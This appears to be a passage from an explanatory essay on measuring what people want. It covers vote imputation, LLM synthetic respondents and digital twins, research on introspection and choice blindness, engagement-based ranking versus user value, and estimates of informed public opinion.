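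Making the best guess about each person can also distort a total. If 70 percent of participants support a proposition and a program cannot tell supporters from opponents, its best guess for every individual is "agree". It will be right 70 percent of the time but report unanimous support. Adding up probabilities instead of yes-or-no guesses would avoid this error, because 100 people who each have a 70 percent chance of agreeing give an expected total of 70 supporters.

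Lequeu and colleagues tested real methods on 14 consultations to see how often the methods misrepresent participants' views. Seven consultations came from Polis, on subjects including climate policy in Austria and the minimum wage in Seattle, and three from Remesh, on subjects including campus protests and American foreign relations. The other four are new datasets from Make.org, on taxation, healthcare, foreign digital interference and the future of Europe. These four contain 89,497 participants and about 1.2 million votes. In the European consultation, which ran in 22 languages, participants voted on an average of 16 out of 4,366 propositions, so a program has to fill in more than 99 percent of the matrix of votes.

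The simplest methods tested copy the votes of similar participants, or a participant's own votes on similar propositions. Another finds the proposition with the closest wording among those the participant has voted on. The test also included factorization, STUMP, and SBGCL, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and propositions. For two methods that use wording, Lequeu and colleagues compared two text models, the multilingual LaBSE and a larger one trained specifically to represent preferences. They also had the language model Qwen3-8B predict a participant's next vote from their past votes. They ran Qwen3-8B on only three consultations, because the European one alone would have needed about 250 million predictions.

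The researchers trained the methods on 70 percent of the votes, used 15 percent to choose settings, and kept 15 percent for testing. These were the main measures:

| Measure | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | The share of votes predicted correctly, with agreement and disagreement counting equally | SBGCL scored highest |
| Approval rate hit ratio | The share of propositions whose approval rate in the completed matrix is statistically plausible given the observed votes | No method exceeded 95 percent on any dataset |
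| Consensus distortion | The largest error in any group's approval rate, averaged over propositions | At least 21.7 points on average |
| Community stability | Whether people who voted alike still form the same groups after the blanks are filled | At most 22.9 out of 100 on average |

Differences in balanced accuracy accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in the approval rate hit ratio, 14 percent in community stability, and 13 percent in consensus distortion between political groups. SBGCL came fifth on approval rates and community stability and sixth on consensus distortion. STUMP offered the best compromise, but no method preserved the overall pattern of opinion. For comparison, the canteen program above has an average consensus distortion of 20 points, because it is exactly right on three propositions and off by 80 points on the fourth.

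When participants had cast more votes, balanced accuracy and consensus distortion improved, but approval rates and community stability hardly did. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that some of the problems come from the methods themselves.

Two features of the test may make the methods look somewhat worse than they are. First, the approval measure treats the observed votes as a random sample of participants. If a platform shows propositions selectively, a prediction that differs from those votes could be right. Second, consensus distortion relies on the votes kept for testing. A small group may have only a handful of these on a given proposition, so one wrong prediction changes its approval rate a lot. Neither point makes accuracy a good guide to collective opinion. Since Qwen3-8B was the only language model to predict votes directly, the study doesn't show how much better today's strongest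 models would do.

### Synthetic respondents

Researchers can create synthetic respondents without any votes. They prompt a language model with a profile, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman with a degree who lives in Ohio, and ask it to answer a survey question as that person, choosing from the permitted answers. They record the model's choice, or the probability it assigns to each answer, repeat the process for perhaps a thousand profiles, and add up the results. A digital twin works the same way but with a much longer profile.

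Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes an early study by Argyle and colleagues (2023) in which a language model matched the vote choices of respondents to a long-running American election survey 90 percent of the time. But a model trained on text about past elections and surveys may be reproducing the result from that text. Synthetic responses can also have the right totals but the wrong spread of opinion. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate social and political groups while playing the part of various Americans. The average ratings were close to those from real surveys, but the individual ratings varied less than real people's.

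In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Jairo Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors further trained six existing language models on Brazilians' political choices. During the 2022 presidential campaign, 267 volunteers compared pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, making 8,719 choices in all. The researchers used the choices and personal characteristics of half the volunteers for training, then had the models predict the choices of the other half from their characteristics.

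LLaMA-2 7B was right 76.7 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 percent, Mistral 7B 69.4 percent and Falcon 7B 69.3 percent. The other two large models were Gemma 7B and LLaMA-3 8B. LLaMA-3 is newer than LLaMA-2 but did not beat it. BERT, a much smaller and older model, did no better than a coin toss. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

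The bundle rule is a harder baseline to beat than a coin toss. It predicts that left-wing volunteers always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing volunteers always choose Bolsonaro's. The language models did better than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65 to 77 percent of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the bundle rule makes no prediction, so their accuracy did not come from party loyalty alone.

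The models were most useful for estimating the whole group's preferences from very few people. The researchers scored each proposal by how often it won its comparisons, and checked how closely the scores from a sample tracked the scores from all 267 volunteers. Scores from a sample of 5 percent, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in the full scores. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more volunteers raised this to roughly 75 percent. When the sample already included a quarter of the volunteers, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

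A sample of 13 people leaves a lot of room for improvement, because it supplies only about 13 comparisons per proposal, and one lucky win moves a score by eight points. The experiment also estimated the views of 267 volunteers rather than those of Brazil's population. Still, it shows that predictions that are wrong about a quarter of the time can improve a total that would otherwise rest on a handful of answers.

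### Accuracy and a person's own consistency

People do not always agree with themselves. If Ruth fills in the same questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, she may repeat only 80 percent of her answers, because she has changed her mind, misread a question or never had a firm view. It seems unfair to expect a machine to match her answers more often than she does. Researchers therefore divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

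normalised accuracy = share of answers the model matches / share of answers the person repeats

A digital twin that matches 68 percent of Ruth's answers scores 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

The twin scores 0.85 but still gets about 32 answers in 100 wrong. A score of 0.85 also may not be hard to reach. If on average 64 percent of people choose the most popular answer to a question, a program that always gives that answer, using no information about Ruth, should score about 0.80 with a typical person who is as consistent as she is.

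A score above 1 would not show that a machine knew people better than they know themselves. Suppose Ruth prefers soup and has a 90 percent chance of ticking it on any given day. Her answers on two separate days match 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A program that always predicts soup matches 90 percent of her answers, so it scores 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82). It beats her only because its prediction never varies and her answers do. Ruth would do just as well if she always predicted soup for herself.

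The best-known result on this scale comes from Park and colleagues (2024), who built digital twins of about 1,000 Americans from long interviews. The twins' normalised accuracy on questions from a major social survey was 0.85, which encouraged the idea that a detailed enough record of a person could stand in for the person.

Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put the idea to a broader test and reached a much less favourable result. They used a public dataset in which Americans had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. Across 19 studies, the people and their twins then answered 164 new questions, on subjects such as fake news and job applications. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) gives the results for 1,784 people and twins running on GPT-4.1:

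| What the model received | Accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| The full record, about 128,000 characters | 0.748 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 |

Almost all of the twins' 75 percent accuracy could have been achieved without knowing anything about the person. The average correlation between a twin's answers and those of its original was only 0.20, compared with about 0.15 when the model had only demographic facts. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins accounted for about 4 percent of the differences between people. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If most people rate a job applicant between 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, a twin that always answers 5 is usually close, but its answers don't distinguish the people who answered 4 from those who answered 6.

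The errors also followed patterns. The twins were too alike in 94 percent of the outcomes, according to a table of research in *Synthetic respondents*. InternetUA reports that they behaved more rationally than their originals, trusted people more, and were more comfortable with hiring by algorithm. They best represented people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

These findings do not directly contradict those of Park and colleagues, because the questions and the material about each person were different, and the 0.85 is normalised while the 0.75 is not. But correlation is closer to what the individual claim requires, because it measures whether a machine can distinguish one person from another. By that standard, GPT-4.1's predictions reflected very little of what made these people different, even though it had hours of their answers. Some researchers propose similar predictors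 for patients who can no longer speak, where the differences between people matter most.

### Synthetic polls against real ones

Estimates for a whole population can be accurate even when predictions about individuals are poor, because the errors can cancel out. Verasight, which sells surveys and so has a stake in the outcome, has tested this repeatedly, first by comparing synthetic answers with those of 1,500 American adults. On familiar questions such as approval of Donald Trump, the synthetic totals were within about four points of the real ones. But the totals hid larger errors for subgroups, which averaged ten points and reached 30 for the smallest, according to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*.

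Pew Research Center, which also depends on surveys, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

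An election provides a stricter test, because no model can have read the result beforehand. For the Senate elections of November 2026, Verasight created 1,000 voter profiles in each of 14 states, using population data that it had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's figures on party identification. Five weeks before the vote, it had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate how each of these imaginary people would vote. It then compared the forecasts with preliminary returns, and with the polling averages from the day of the forecast:

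| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. By this measure, the polls were slightly more accurate. About half of the gap comes from the synthetic forecasts' stronger Republican lean. If each method's average lean were zero and nothing else changed, the typical error would be 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 for the polls. Fourteen races on one day also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a late national swing would affect them all. However, the synthetic method itself relied on surveys, since Verasight built the profiles with Pew's data on real people.

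GPT-6-sol generally got the direction of differences between groups right but made them too small, while Pew's synthetic respondents made them too large. Because the error can run either way, researchers can't correct it with a standard adjustment, and finding the right one for a new question would require a survey of real people. Verasight's largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose views are the hardest to infer from party loyalty.

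Newer and larger models have not reliably solved these problems. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found no dependable improvement from moving to GPT-5. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes an attempt to build the strongest system the company could, in which neither newer models, combinations of models nor more simulated people was decisive. These tests cover only some of the available models, and none shows that improvement is impossible.

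Stable results are not necessarily accurate either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three successive weeks, comparing three samples of people with 21 synthetic samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing people's answers. A company that repeated a synthetic survey to check it could easily mistake this consistency for evidence that the results were accurate.

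More favourable evidence comes from a study, reported by CMOtech UK, in which a synthetic audience produced results close to those of human samples. The study suggests using such audiences for exploratory work before a larger human survey. It also found that the choice of online panel alone could change a survey's conclusions. Coming close to panels that disagree with each other is less of an achievement than coming close to the population, but it may be enough for a company choosing which of twenty slogans to test properly.

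Predictions are less accurate for questions that no survey has asked. *Synthetic respondents* summarises work by Kim and Lee (2024), who trained a model on a long-running American survey. Given one person who held an opinion and one who did not, the model rated the one who held it as more likely to do so 87 percent of the time when the question had appeared in its training data, and 73 percent of the time when it had not. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

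### Measurement or forecast

The computer scientist Benjamin Recht has asked whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A poll about the tram line measures what residents say about it that week. An election poll also has to estimate who will vote, which makes it partly a forecast. Dimock considers surveys well suited to measuring attitudes and fairly accurate about which candidate respondents prefer, but thinks predicting turnout will always be imperfect, partly because people are bad at predicting their own behaviour.

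Synthetic respondents only forecast people's answers, and Verasight calls them "predictions, not measurements of public opinion". *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's website, likewise places them closer to election forecasts and MRP than to polls. MRP uses a large survey to estimate the views of each type of person, then combines those estimates according to how many people of each type live in each area.

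Polls also rely on models. Pew's reweighting uses a model of the people who never answered, who are the great majority. The difference is that a poll also collects new answers, which can show that the model is wrong. If the tram's estimated cost doubles on Tuesday, a poll on Thursday can find that support has collapsed. A language model can only estimate how residents would react, and the town could check that estimate only by asking them.

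A forecast can still be useful if readers know that it is a forecast. According to Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, the news site Axios presented findings on maternal health from a company called Aaru as a poll of American adults, although no people had answered the questions. Axios later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm.

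## Where choices, self-reports and considered judgments part

A poll shows at best what people say they want, and sales records show what they buy. Either is a good guide to what people want only if they know what they want and act on it. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they chose something, and sometimes do not object when a researcher swaps their choice for its opposite. Research on social media has found that people may spend time on posts they say they do not want to see, or on platforms they wish did not exist.

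### Knowing one's own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic evidence against self-knowledge. In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. Almost four times as many people picked the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

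Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint afterwards. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

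Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice. The explanation is right when the real cause is obvious and plausible, and wrong otherwise. They admitted that they had designed their experiments around influences they expected people to miss, and that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations.

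These experiments test whether people know the causes of their choices, which is different from knowing their preferences. Ruth may not realise that she started buying burgers because they are at the top of the menu, but still know that she prefers them. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which a person might observe accurately, with the causes of that process.

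Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that comes closer to preferences. People wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who felt they had done so freely moved towards the view they had argued for. When the researchers, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one. They could say what they thought now, but had not noticed that it had changed.

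More recent evidence suggests greater self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Each person then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and a computer separately estimated these weights from the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a similar study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

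The participants may have been unusually attentive, because the researchers told them at the start to notice how they made their choices. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded.

Morris and colleagues tested whether the participants were only drawing conclusions from their own behaviour by showing other people all of one participant's choices and paying them to estimate that participant's weights accurately. These observers did worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own priorities that others can't learn by watching them. The experiment does not show whether people know more than a machine does, because the computer's estimates served as the correct answers.

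### Choice blindness

If people know what they prefer, they should notice when they get something else. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped in the face the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

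Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time, and no more than 26 percent even counting suspicions they mentioned later. Most gave reasons for the choice they had not made, as confidently and in as much detail as for their real choices, and some cited features found only on the face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

Choosing which of two strangers looks nicer has low stakes, so later experiments tested moral and political opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed two of each participant's answers on a survey of moral questions, and 69 percent of participants missed at least one reversal.

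Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people how they would vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased" (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). The experimenter secretly covered 113 participants' answers with a sheet of altered ones that favoured the other side, changing an average of 6.8 answers per person. Participants then had to defend about four of the altered answers, and corrected 22 percent of them. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92 percent of participants accepted a total that put them in the opposite political camp.

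Some also changed how they intended to vote. On a 100-millimetre scale, people with altered answers moved an average of 16 millimetres towards the side the false total favoured. In a control group with unaltered answers, the average was under two. Hall and colleagues report that 48 percent were willing to consider changing sides, although polls had found at most 10 percent open to it. However, the 48 percent includes about 18 percent of participants who had been undecided from the start. The trick's effect is clearer from the 10 percent who went from firmly supporting one coalition to firmly supporting the other, and the 19 percent who went from supporting one to being undecided.

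The change in votes did not recur in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar test in person with 56 people in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential election, and an online version that 3,106 people completed. Participants missed 60 percent of the altered answers in person and 55 percent online, but nobody tested in person switched candidates. Online, the researchers told people that a complex algorithm had found their opinions closer to the candidate they opposed. Only 5 percent changed their vote, compared with 3.9 percent of a control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Argentina was highly polarised at the time, and some participants said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side.

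People may also notice more than they admit. Rieznik and colleagues found that participants were less confident in altered answers even when they did not correct them. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025) swapped photographs that 64 people had chosen and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not participants said anything, and participants often failed to report swaps they had noticed. Some may have been reluctant to accuse the experimenter or assumed they had pressed the wrong key. A wider pupil doesn't prove that someone consciously knew about a swap, and some of the comparisons involved only about a dozen people. Still, people probably miss fewer swaps than the early experiments suggested.

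Even so, the original Swedish questionnaires would have been a better record of what participants had answered than their own memories a few minutes later, though that is far from knowing what they wanted. Someone who has just argued sincerely for a lower petrol tax may now prefer one, and *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that such changes can last. A machine relying on the original answers would then be out of date.

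### Personality from Facebook Likes

One well-known study seems to show a computer knowing people better than they know themselves. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-question test of five broad personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. A program estimated each person's traits from their Facebook Likes, the pages and products they had publicly approved of. The program was repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of the volunteers and tested on the remaining tenth, according to *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, which reused the estimates.

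The program's estimates had an average correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for Facebook friends who filled in a questionnaire about the volunteers. Squared, these correlations mean that the program's estimates accounted for 31 percent of the variation in the volunteers' scores and the friends' for 24 percent. Only spouses rivalled the program, according to Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality*.

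This comparison between a computer and a person's friends used the volunteers' own answers as the standard of accuracy, so it could not show that the computer was more accurate than the volunteers. Youyou and colleagues also used personality scores from Likes and from the volunteers' own answers to predict facts about people's lives, including their health, substance use and political attitudes. For some of these, the scores from Likes were better predictors.

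But the volunteers had answered general questions about their personality and were not trying to predict these things. A direct question, such as whether they smoked, would probably have done better than either set of scores. Likes may also contain information about habits and politics that has little to do with personality, such as support for a party.

Traits also differ from wants. If we know that Ruth is conscientious and introverted, we still know little about whether she would rather have a tram line or lower taxes. Traits are also easier to estimate than most wants, because a trait score combines many answers, so some of the errors cancel out. This may be part of the reason why estimates based on Likes correlated at 0.56 with people's traits, while the answers of the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested correlated at only 0.20 with people's own answers.

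### Three standards for "better than the person"

Researchers could judge a contest between Priya and a machine by what she later chooses, how satisfied she later is, or which choice she endorses, meaning she looks back and thinks it was the right one.

Suppose Priya is free on Thursday evenings and can watch videos, go swimming or attend a Portuguese class. Over ten weeks she watches videos six times and does each of the other things twice. She rates each evening out of ten the next morning. The videos average 5, swimming averages 8, and the class averages only 4 because it is hard and she is tired. At the end she says she should have gone to the class every time, because she wants to be able to talk to her partner's parents.

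| Standard | What the researchers check | What Priya wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Later choice | What she did most often | Videos |
| Later satisfaction | Which evenings she rated highest | Swimming |
| Later endorsement | What she thinks she should have done | The class |

Each Monday, Priya predicts that she will go to the class, and a program predicts that she will watch videos instead. Judged by what she later chooses, the program is right six times and she is right twice. Judged by which choice she endorses, she is right every time and the program never is. Judged by how satisfied she is, a second program that recommended swimming would do better than both. All three standards are reasonable, so a claim that a machine knows better than Priya means little unless it specifies which one it uses.

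Each standard also has a weakness. Later choice is the easiest to measure, but many different preferences can produce the same behaviour. Satisfaction ratings cover only the evenings Priya actually had. If she swims only when she is full of energy, she might rate a swim on a bad day a 4, and researchers could find out only by having her choose at random. Satisfaction also leaves out Priya's reason for wanting to go to the class. Endorsement captures that reason, but the Swedish experiment shows that people may endorse a position they never took, simply because it appears to be theirs.

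A fair contest also needs some time between the prediction and the choice. If Priya is looking at two homes, she can predict her choice by making it. But if someone asks her in January which kind of home she will rent in June, she has to guess what she will have learned and how she will feel by then. A machine with records of thousands of people going through the same decision might do better.

### Engagement and value

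Online platforms generally use people's later choices as their standard. They predict what each person will click on, watch or reply to, and show more of it. These clicks, views and replies are called engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a mathematical model of how this approach can go wrong even if a platform's only aim is to make its users happy.

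Their opening example, much like Omar and his cake, is a party guest who keeps eating potato chips but may be hoping the host will take the bowl away rather than refill it. In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, such as a post or a video. The deliberate self cares about how the time is spent, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones.

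The user sees one item after another. After each item, the deliberate self still wants more with probability *q*. The item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, and then the user goes on to the next one whatever the deliberate self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. An item is worth *v* on average to the deliberate self while it is still interested, and nothing once it has lost interest. Every item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

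A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the deliberate self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. The second lasts until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each with a net value of −*W*. Adding the phases together gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

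The deliberate self decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected value is negative. Suppose that *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. Here are some feeds the platform could offer:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |
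| More interesting | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |

As the feed gets more moreish, the user views more items and gets less out of them. A visit to the extremely moreish feed would last 19 items and have a value of −4, so the user quits altogether. The platform sees engagement rise steadily and then suddenly fall to zero.

The very moreish feed and the more interesting feed both produce visits that average 13 items. A platform that measures only average visit length cannot tell them apart, although one is worth more than three times as much to the user as the other.

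Moreish content is not always bad in the model, because what appeals to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable for the deliberate one. Suppose that *v* rises with moreishness, as *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, while *q* stays at 0.9. The best feed for the user then has a *p* of 0.5, which gives 11 items and a value of 6, compared with 10 items and a value of 5 when *p* is 0. A platform that maximised engagement would raise *p* to about 0.9, and the user would view almost 19 items and get no net value from them.

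The model shows how engagement and value could diverge, but not how often they do. It also equates the user with the deliberate self, which is disputed. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a platform could not learn from behaviour alone whether this assumption is right. In the model, the deliberate self always decides whether to open the app, but may not decide how long to stay. This suggests that a platform could learn more from whether people come back than from how long they stay.

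### Twitter's ranking and what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) looked for this gap on Twitter, now called X. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

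Overall, people preferred the tweets that the ranking had selected, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with how much the ratings typically vary. For political tweets, they instead preferred the latest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so for politics, engagement and stated preferences conflicted.

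The political tweets that the ranking selected were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, than those from accounts that readers had chosen to follow. Across all topics, the tweets it selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers' choices of whom to follow cannot explain these differences, because the comparison tweets came from the accounts they had chosen.

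Milli and colleagues then worked out what each person's feed would have looked like with the ten tweets that person most wanted. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because they left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so people's stated preferences weren't simply more high-minded than their clicks.

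The study is limited by its sample, which was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and by its small pool of about 20 tweets per person. The researchers suggest that people might welcome civil tweets from the other side if there were more of them. The study also compares engagement with stated preferences, not with reflective ones. A quick "no" to an angry tweet may be more thoughtful than lingering on it, but it doesn't come from long reflection.

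### Platforms that people use but wish did not exist

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, behaviour is misleading because part of the user makes a mistake, but it can also be misleading when nobody does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studies TikTok and Instagram, which people may join partly because being left out is unpleasant. An earlier draft (2023) mentions luxury brands as another example, since people without them may seem to have low status.

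Suppose all 100 students in a college use an app. Each is $10 worse off than if the app didn't exist, because it takes up time they would have spent together. But a student who left while the others stayed would miss every invitation and be $50 worse off than if the app didn't exist. So each student sensibly stays, and would want at least $40 to be the only one to leave.

Economists usually estimate a product's value from what people would pay for it, or what they would accept to give it up, assuming no one else changes their behavior. By that method, the app gives the students $4,000 of benefits (100 × $40), but it actually costs them $1,000 (100 × $10), and they would vote unanimously to abolish it.

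Bursztyn and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with college students, whose answers could have financial consequences. By the usual method, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm to people who do not use the platforms, both platforms made the students worse off. Even active users preferred a world without the platforms. The results may not hold for other people, because college students may suffer more from being left out.

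This problem is harder than impulsiveness for a machine that infers preferences from behaviour. The machine could correctly infer that each student would rather use the app than be the only one to leave it. But it would be wrong to add up these preferences and conclude that the students want the app to exist. They never get to choose between a college with the app and one without it, so no record of their individual choices can directly show which they prefer. To find out, somebody has to ask them or give them a way to decide together.

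The same problem could affect other collective questions. A town's traffic data might show that nearly everyone drives to work, even though most residents would prefer a town where everyone took the tram. They drive because the trams are infrequent, and the trams stay infrequent because so few people ride them.

### When behaviour is the better evidence

There is also a good case for trusting behaviour over what people say. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Ruth gives up nothing when she ticks soup on a questionnaire, but when she buys a burger she gives up her money and the soup. Someone who tells a researcher that she wants less anger in her feed, or that Portuguese matters more to her than videos, may be describing the person she would like to be. If Priya stays at home every year and then says she should have gone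 to the class, her friends may reasonably conclude that she does not want to learn Portuguese very much.

Research on social media gives some support to this view. Twitter allowed people to switch off the ranking and see the latest tweets instead, so those who kept it on had an alternative. Overall, participants in the study by Milli and colleagues rated the ranked tweets slightly higher. Choice blindness is a reason to doubt what people say as well as what they choose, since many people in Sweden sincerely defended opinions they had rejected a few minutes before.

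However, swiping to the next video takes about as much effort as ticking a box on a survey, and less thought. The argument that choices reveal more than answers because they require sacrifice is strong when people give up something substantial after time to consider it, as when they buy a house or leave a job. It is weak for most of the clicks and pauses that platforms record. It also fails for the college app, because students who leave lose out, so staying does not show that they are glad the app exists.

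Researchers can give people more reason to mean what they say by attaching consequences to it, as Bursztyn and colleagues did. They can also check whether people try to make their behaviour match their words. Suppose 100 users of a video app say they want to watch less, and the app offers them a free daily limit. If 30 set one and keep to it, their behaviour now supports their words. The other 70 may not have meant it, or may never have got around to finding the setting. The company could test this by switching the limit on for all 70 and letting them remove it with one tap. If 60 removed it on the first evening, they probably hadn't meant what they said, although some might just have wanted one more video. If 60 left it on for months, their earlier viewing would have been a poor guide to what they wanted.

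## What people would want if they were informed and had reflected

People's poll answers may differ from their reflective preferences because few people study a question before a pollster asks it. Political scientists have tried to estimate reflective preferences from survey data and to observe them in deliberative polls. Some philosophers have used a similar idea to explain what is good for a person.

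### Enlightened preferences

The survey method compares people who know a lot about politics with similar people who know little. As Econlib (2008) explains, researchers quiz respondents on facts such as how many senators each state has, ask for their opinions on policies, and record characteristics such as income, gender, race and party. They then estimate what everyone would think if they all got top marks but were otherwise unchanged. Political scientists call these estimates enlightened preferences.

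Larry Bartels, Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter helped develop the idea, and Scott Althaus applied it to a wide range of policy questions in his book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. The book quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of perfect information, which includes what people would learn by living through the consequences of every option and so covers much more than a quiz about senators measures.

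For a question with two answers, the method uses the logit formula again:

P(person *i* supports the policy) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*z*ᵢ)]

*z*ᵢ = *a* + *b* × *k*ᵢ + *c* × *x*ᵢ + *d* × *k*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ

Here *k*ᵢ is the person's quiz score and *x*ᵢ is another characteristic, such as 1 for a graduate and 0 for anyone else. A real study has many characteristics, each with its own terms. A computer finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that best fit the survey. The researcher then replaces every quiz score with the maximum, *K*, and averages the new probabilities over all *N* people:

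enlightened support = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ 1 / [1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × *K* + *c* × *x*ᵢ + *d* × *K* × *x*ᵢ))]

Suppose a town is considering a charge for driving into the centre, and the method produces these figures:

| | Share of adults | Support now | Estimated support if fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a degree | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| With a degree | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Whole town | 100% | 44% | 54% |

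The majority changes from opposing the charge to supporting it, although nobody has changed their mind. The last term in *z*ᵢ, an interaction, allows knowledge to raise support in one group and lower it in the other. Without it, knowledge would have to shift support in the same direction in both groups.

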